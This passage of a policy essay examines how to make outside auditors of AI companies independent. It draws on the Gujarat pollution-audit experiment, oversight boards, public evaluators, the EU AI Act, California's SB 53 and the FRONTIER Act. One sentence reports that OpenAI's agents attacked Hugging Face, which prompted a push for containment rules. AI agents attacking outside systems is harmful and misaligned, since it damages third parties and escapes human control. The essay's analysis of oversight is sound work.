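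The old fee appeared too low to cover a proper audit, which cost about 40,000 rupees for a textile plant, the most common type in the sample. Many auditors were presumably skipping measurements. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the researchers' own teams found that 59 percent did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit.

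Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as legal. The new rules reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants that had not hired them. Better auditors joining the new scheme therefore can't explain the improvement.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The difference also depends on a few very dirty plants under the old rules, and it shrinks to about 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the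 most extreme readings. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the researchers' own network, reports a 28 percent cut in air and water pollutants, which sounds firmer than the article's estimates.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. They tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed, but reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state. Software now picks the auditor, and the plant still pays for the audit, at a fixed price.

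### Applying it to a few AI companies

Assigning evaluators at random would remove their incentive to soften a report in the hope of being invited back. In the earlier example, an evaluator who included a harsh passage could expect to lose 0.8 of a future investigation. Under a random draw, the report wouldn't affect the evaluator's chances of getting the next investigation, so the expected loss would be zero.

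But choosing auditors at random requires a large enough pool. Gujarat's plants used 42 audit firms in the first year. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, mostly at a handful of nonprofits and government institutes. These groups also specialize, some in deception and others in biological weapons, so an organizer could draw only from those qualified for the job. If three groups qualified and one was already working inside a rival company, only two would be left to choose from.

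Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where an auditor needs time to learn how a client works, and auditors of a frontier AI company would surely need that time. But auditors may grow friendly with the people they audit. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, which found that auditors were more lenient with places they had inspected before.

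Checking the auditors would also be harder than in Gujarat, where a second team could return to the same chimney, typically ten days later, and measure the same pollutant. A second team could repeat a jailbreak test if the company kept an unchanged copy of the model. But METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before was a judgment with a wide margin of error. If a second team said 1.5 times, nobody could tell which was right. Accuracy bonuses would work only for the measurable parts of an evaluation, and might lead evaluators to neglect the rest.

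The Gujarat plants also had reason to fear an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. That fits the finding that only the dirtiest plants cleaned up. In Rubio-Licht (2026), *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, similarly says that outside testers of AI "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", such as a duty to fix what they find.

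Having few auditors might work in AI's favor. Duflo and colleagues note that each auditor in such a market has a more valuable reputation to protect, even if its clients choose and pay it. But they add that recent US history shows reputation isn't enough without a regulator.

A levy on revenue could fund a central pool. At an illustrative rate of 0.1 percent, companies with combined annual revenue of $100 billion would contribute $100 million a year. Brundage and colleagues also mention that insurers, or businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, could pay. Insurers have good reason to want accurate results because they pay for accidents, but they would have little reason to fund an audit of harms they don't cover, such as an unfair criminal sentence.

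### Accreditation and an oversight board

Raji and colleagues propose a national board that would vet auditors, arrange their access and discipline those who break the rules. A central fund could pay for audits, and a public database of complaints would help choose targets. Auditors would no longer have to negotiate access with each system's owner or risk a lawsuit to get it. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act already has a regulator mediate between researchers and platforms, but Raji and colleagues would also admit journalists, law firms and advocacy groups.

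A board can arrange access without giving the auditor a copy of the system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests companies' face-recognition programs through an interface that protects the underlying models.

The evidence for these ideas comes from other industries. Car owners tend to abandon emissions-testing stations that fail their cars, which rewards lenient stations. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect financial auditors. One study found that its inspections improved audits by driving weaker auditors out of the market. In another, food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60 percent of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomized trial found that training and peer review made them more consistent. Evidence that strict licensing improves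 quality is weaker, so Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation by a professional body. They acknowledge that these features may work only in combination, since access does little good if the auditor isn't independent.

The board could then withdraw accreditation from an examiner who sells secrets, which is reasonable, but it could also withdraw it from an inconvenient critic. Buolamwini, Gebru and ProPublica needed nobody's approval for their audits. Accreditation would do less harm if examiners needed it only to see private information and anyone could still test what is public.

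Complaints are also an imperfect way to choose targets. Raji and colleagues cite evidence that people in low-income and minority neighborhoods are less likely to complain about street conditions.

#### The plan for frontier AI

Brundage and colleagues have written the most detailed plan for auditing frontier AI, with four levels of assurance. The first, roughly the best current practice, would be the baseline for every frontier developer. The second, meant for the leading companies, covers the whole company, gives auditors more private information and relies less on what the company tells them. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, partly because it is hard to prove that nothing is missing. For example, an employee could disable a safeguard, or carry a model's weights out on a USB stick, and leave little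 trace.

They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the PCAOB, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Limited legal protection would help auditors who fear being sued over an honest report and might otherwise turn down the riskiest systems, where an audit would be most useful.

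Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular way to pay auditors, though they wanted progress toward alternatives to company payment by the end of 2026. In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client supplies more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees. An auditor that earned all its fees in equal shares from the six companies in the White House agreement would get 16.7 percent from each, which exceeds both limits. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher threshold, or auditors with other kinds of clients. Several members of the group work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo, that could gain business from the plan. That is a reason to check their proposals but not to dismiss them, because they also know the work better than almost anyone.

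Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed running their own industry body to test advanced models before release, Rubio-Licht reports. The talks followed a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who cited the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority as an example to follow. US securities firms fund that authority through fees. Pooling the money would stop any single company from threatening the examiner's income, but the companies could still threaten it together.

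### Public evaluators

A government evaluator doesn't need money from an algorithm's owner. The UK AI Security Institute has annual funding of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, according to Brundage and colleagues. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. It publishes more about its methods and findings than other government evaluators. But developers take part voluntarily and have a lot of influence over the terms, so the institute, like METR, has no guarantee of access, despite its secure funding.

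The British institute's US counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. It made voluntary testing agreements with developers under its earlier name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The government refocused it on national security in 2025. Brundage and colleagues say it has far fewer resources than the British institute.

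CAISSI's independence is now in doubt. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the center. The PBS News version of a November Associated Press investigation, *AP sources* (2026), says that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the center is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

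A White House official told The Information that there had been coordination problems, which is plausible when several agencies deal with AI, and elected leaders are entitled to direct government policy. But White House officials negotiate with the companies that CAISI tests. They might want a mild report on a company that has just signed an agreement, or a harsh one on a company that has criticized the president. If the center doesn't publish its findings, outsiders can't tell whether officials have influenced them in this way. A law could reduce the risk by giving the center its own budget and a fixed-term director, and by requiring it to publish.

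### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act gives the most power to examiners whom the owner did not choose. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate them. It can demand access to a model, including its source code, if a company's documents don't show whether it has complied or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk across the EU. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a risk. Examiners get these powers only when the Commission decides to use them, so a researcher with a good idea for an audit still has to persuade the Commission to act.

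AI companies can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to look for qualified outside evaluators before releasing their riskiest models, but they may go ahead if they can't find any. After release, they must give an adequate number of evaluators free access, including to versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to sue or ban evaluators who follow certain rules, which is close to the safe harbor that researchers have asked for. But each company writes its own criteria for choosing evaluators, and evaluators with free access still need someone to pay their salaries. As of January 2026, Meta and Chinese developers had not signed, according to Brundage and colleagues.

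California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess their new models. A company can comply by reporting that it used none. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, but it neither funds nor protects outside evaluators.

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and several colleagues from both parties introduced on July 23, 2026. It would require independent audits and incident reports, and a developer's duties would depend on its size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, traces it to a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. After OpenAI's agents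 attacked Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for a committee vote in September and for added language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Rubio-Licht adds that the bill would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators in their work. That would guarantee evaluators some paying customers, but requiring an audit doesn't by itself stop a company from choosing its auditor. The bill will expire if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

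The six companies' pledge to hire outside auditors by December 31 implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Each company will choose its auditor a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31. The accord provides no money or protection for anyone the companies don't hire.

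In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei went further, calling for laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies, and would let the government block risky training. That last power would give an evaluator's warning the kind of force that the threat of disconnection had in Gujarat. The evaluators' independence would still depend on who chose and paid them. If the law leaves that to the company, the likely result is an arrangement like Anthropic's with Accenture.

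### Fee-shifting, bounties and shared computing power

Smaller changes could help examiners without creating a new institution. Under fee-shifting, an owner who loses in court pays the examiner's costs. In the earlier overcharging example, the audit cost $200,000 and had a 30 percent chance of success. With full fee-shifting, the examiner pays only after losing, and the break-even stake falls from about $667,000 to $467,000:

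0.7 × $200,000 / 0.3 ≈ $467,000

An examiner still has to find the money in advance, as the ACLU did in Idaho. US law also makes expert fees harder to recover than lawyers' fees. In *West Virginia University Hospitals v. Casey* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a civil rights fee statute did not cover expert fees. Congress soon changed this for job discrimination and some other claims. Allowing recovery of expert fees in every successful case about an algorithm would help most where data analysis is the main expense.

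A bounty pays for a finding directly and doesn't require a lawsuit. In the same example, it would have to exceed $667,000 to attract one examiner. If two equally good examiners raced for a single prize, it would have to exceed twice that to attract both. Whoever offers the bounty decides which flaws count, so Raji and colleagues suggest that public bodies run bounties rather than the algorithm's owner. Brundage and colleagues propose rewards for whistleblowers, who may already know what a company has hidden from its auditor and don't have to pay for an investigation.

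Public computing clusters would also reduce the cost of computing for examiners. SB 53 set up a group to plan one for California, called CalCompute, though building it depends on future funding. Examiners could use such a cluster to study models whose weights anyone can download, or to analyze data they already have. They couldn't use it to run Claude or ChatGPT without the developer's permission, because the developers don't release the weights. The people who allocate time on the cluster would also influence which audits happen.

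### Leaked secrets and dangerous capabilities

Every design that admits more examiners increases the risk of a leak. Hurel and colleagues wrote their framework for RUSI, a British defense and security institute, after three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all. They list seven risks of outside access:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- tampering
- ways around its safeguards
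- accidental exposure
- stolen login details
- access that continues after the work ends

The framework rates each risk for six types of access, from sending ordinary queries to using the company's computers. It then suggests protections and specifies whether the developer or the evaluator should provide them. An evaluator who needs a model's internal activations for two weeks might get access only to those activations during that time. This is a better response to companies than a general appeal to openness, because a company that refuses access would have to say which risk it fears and why the suggested protection isn't enough.

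The ratings are expert judgments, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. The framework doesn't show how often leaks happen or how much each protection reduces them. Google supported the project, and AI companies took part in the workshops, which probably makes the framework more acceptable to them. It also gives them a detailed list of reasons to refuse evaluators access. The protections also cost money, and small groups would find them hardest to afford, as with the secure environments for platform data. A central fund could pay for facilities that many evaluators share.

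### Small developers, capture and consultancies

Mandatory audits also burden the companies that undergo them. Raji and colleagues cite an estimate that US public companies spend an average of $2.2 million to comply with post-Enron financial reporting rules. An AI audit at that price would cost 11 percent of annual revenue for a startup that brings in $20 million, and about 0.004 percent for a company that brings in $50 billion. Brundage and colleagues accept that some startups might abandon a product rather than pay for an audit. Size thresholds solve most of this problem. SB 53 applies its main duties only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the FRONTIER Act would also vary its requirements by size. A small company with a dangerous model might then escape scrutiny. That is a good reason to let a regulator order an audit of a small company when there is evidence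 of a serious risk.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Leading AI companies can afford evaluators more easily than new rivals can, so they might welcome a rule requiring every company to have them. OpenAI and Anthropic do support such rules, but this is weak evidence for the suspicion, because a company that feared a serious accident would support them too. The charge also fits some parts of Amodei's plan badly, since a government power to block risky training would fall hardest on companies with the most advanced models, including Anthropic.

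This criticism is more convincing when companies can choose their own auditors. They can satisfy the law with a friendly report and use it to reassure customers, while smaller rivals have to pay for the same report from smaller budgets. Some lawmakers might also protect audited companies from lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving broad protection in return for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off.

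Evaluators can lose out as well if large professional firms take over the work, as Terzis and colleagues warned could happen under the Digital Services Act. Accreditation, insurance and security rules would favor these firms because they can spread the cost of compliance over many clients. But large firms also have the money to survive a lawsuit and the staff to audit several companies at once. Brundage and colleagues suggest that large firms use specialist evaluators as subcontractors, and that academics train as auditors to enlarge the field.

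A more specific worry is that large firms have other things to sell. Many people blame Enron's accounting failures partly on the consulting fees that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned from the company. Private emissions-testing stations with more services to sell were more likely to pass cars that exceeded emissions limits. But another study found that such opportunities did not affect the quality of expert reports on company takeovers. Raji and colleagues suggest that an oversight board could forbid auditors to sell other services to the companies they audit. For AI, the ban would also have to cover joint sales to other customers, or it would miss Accenture's partnership with Anthropic.
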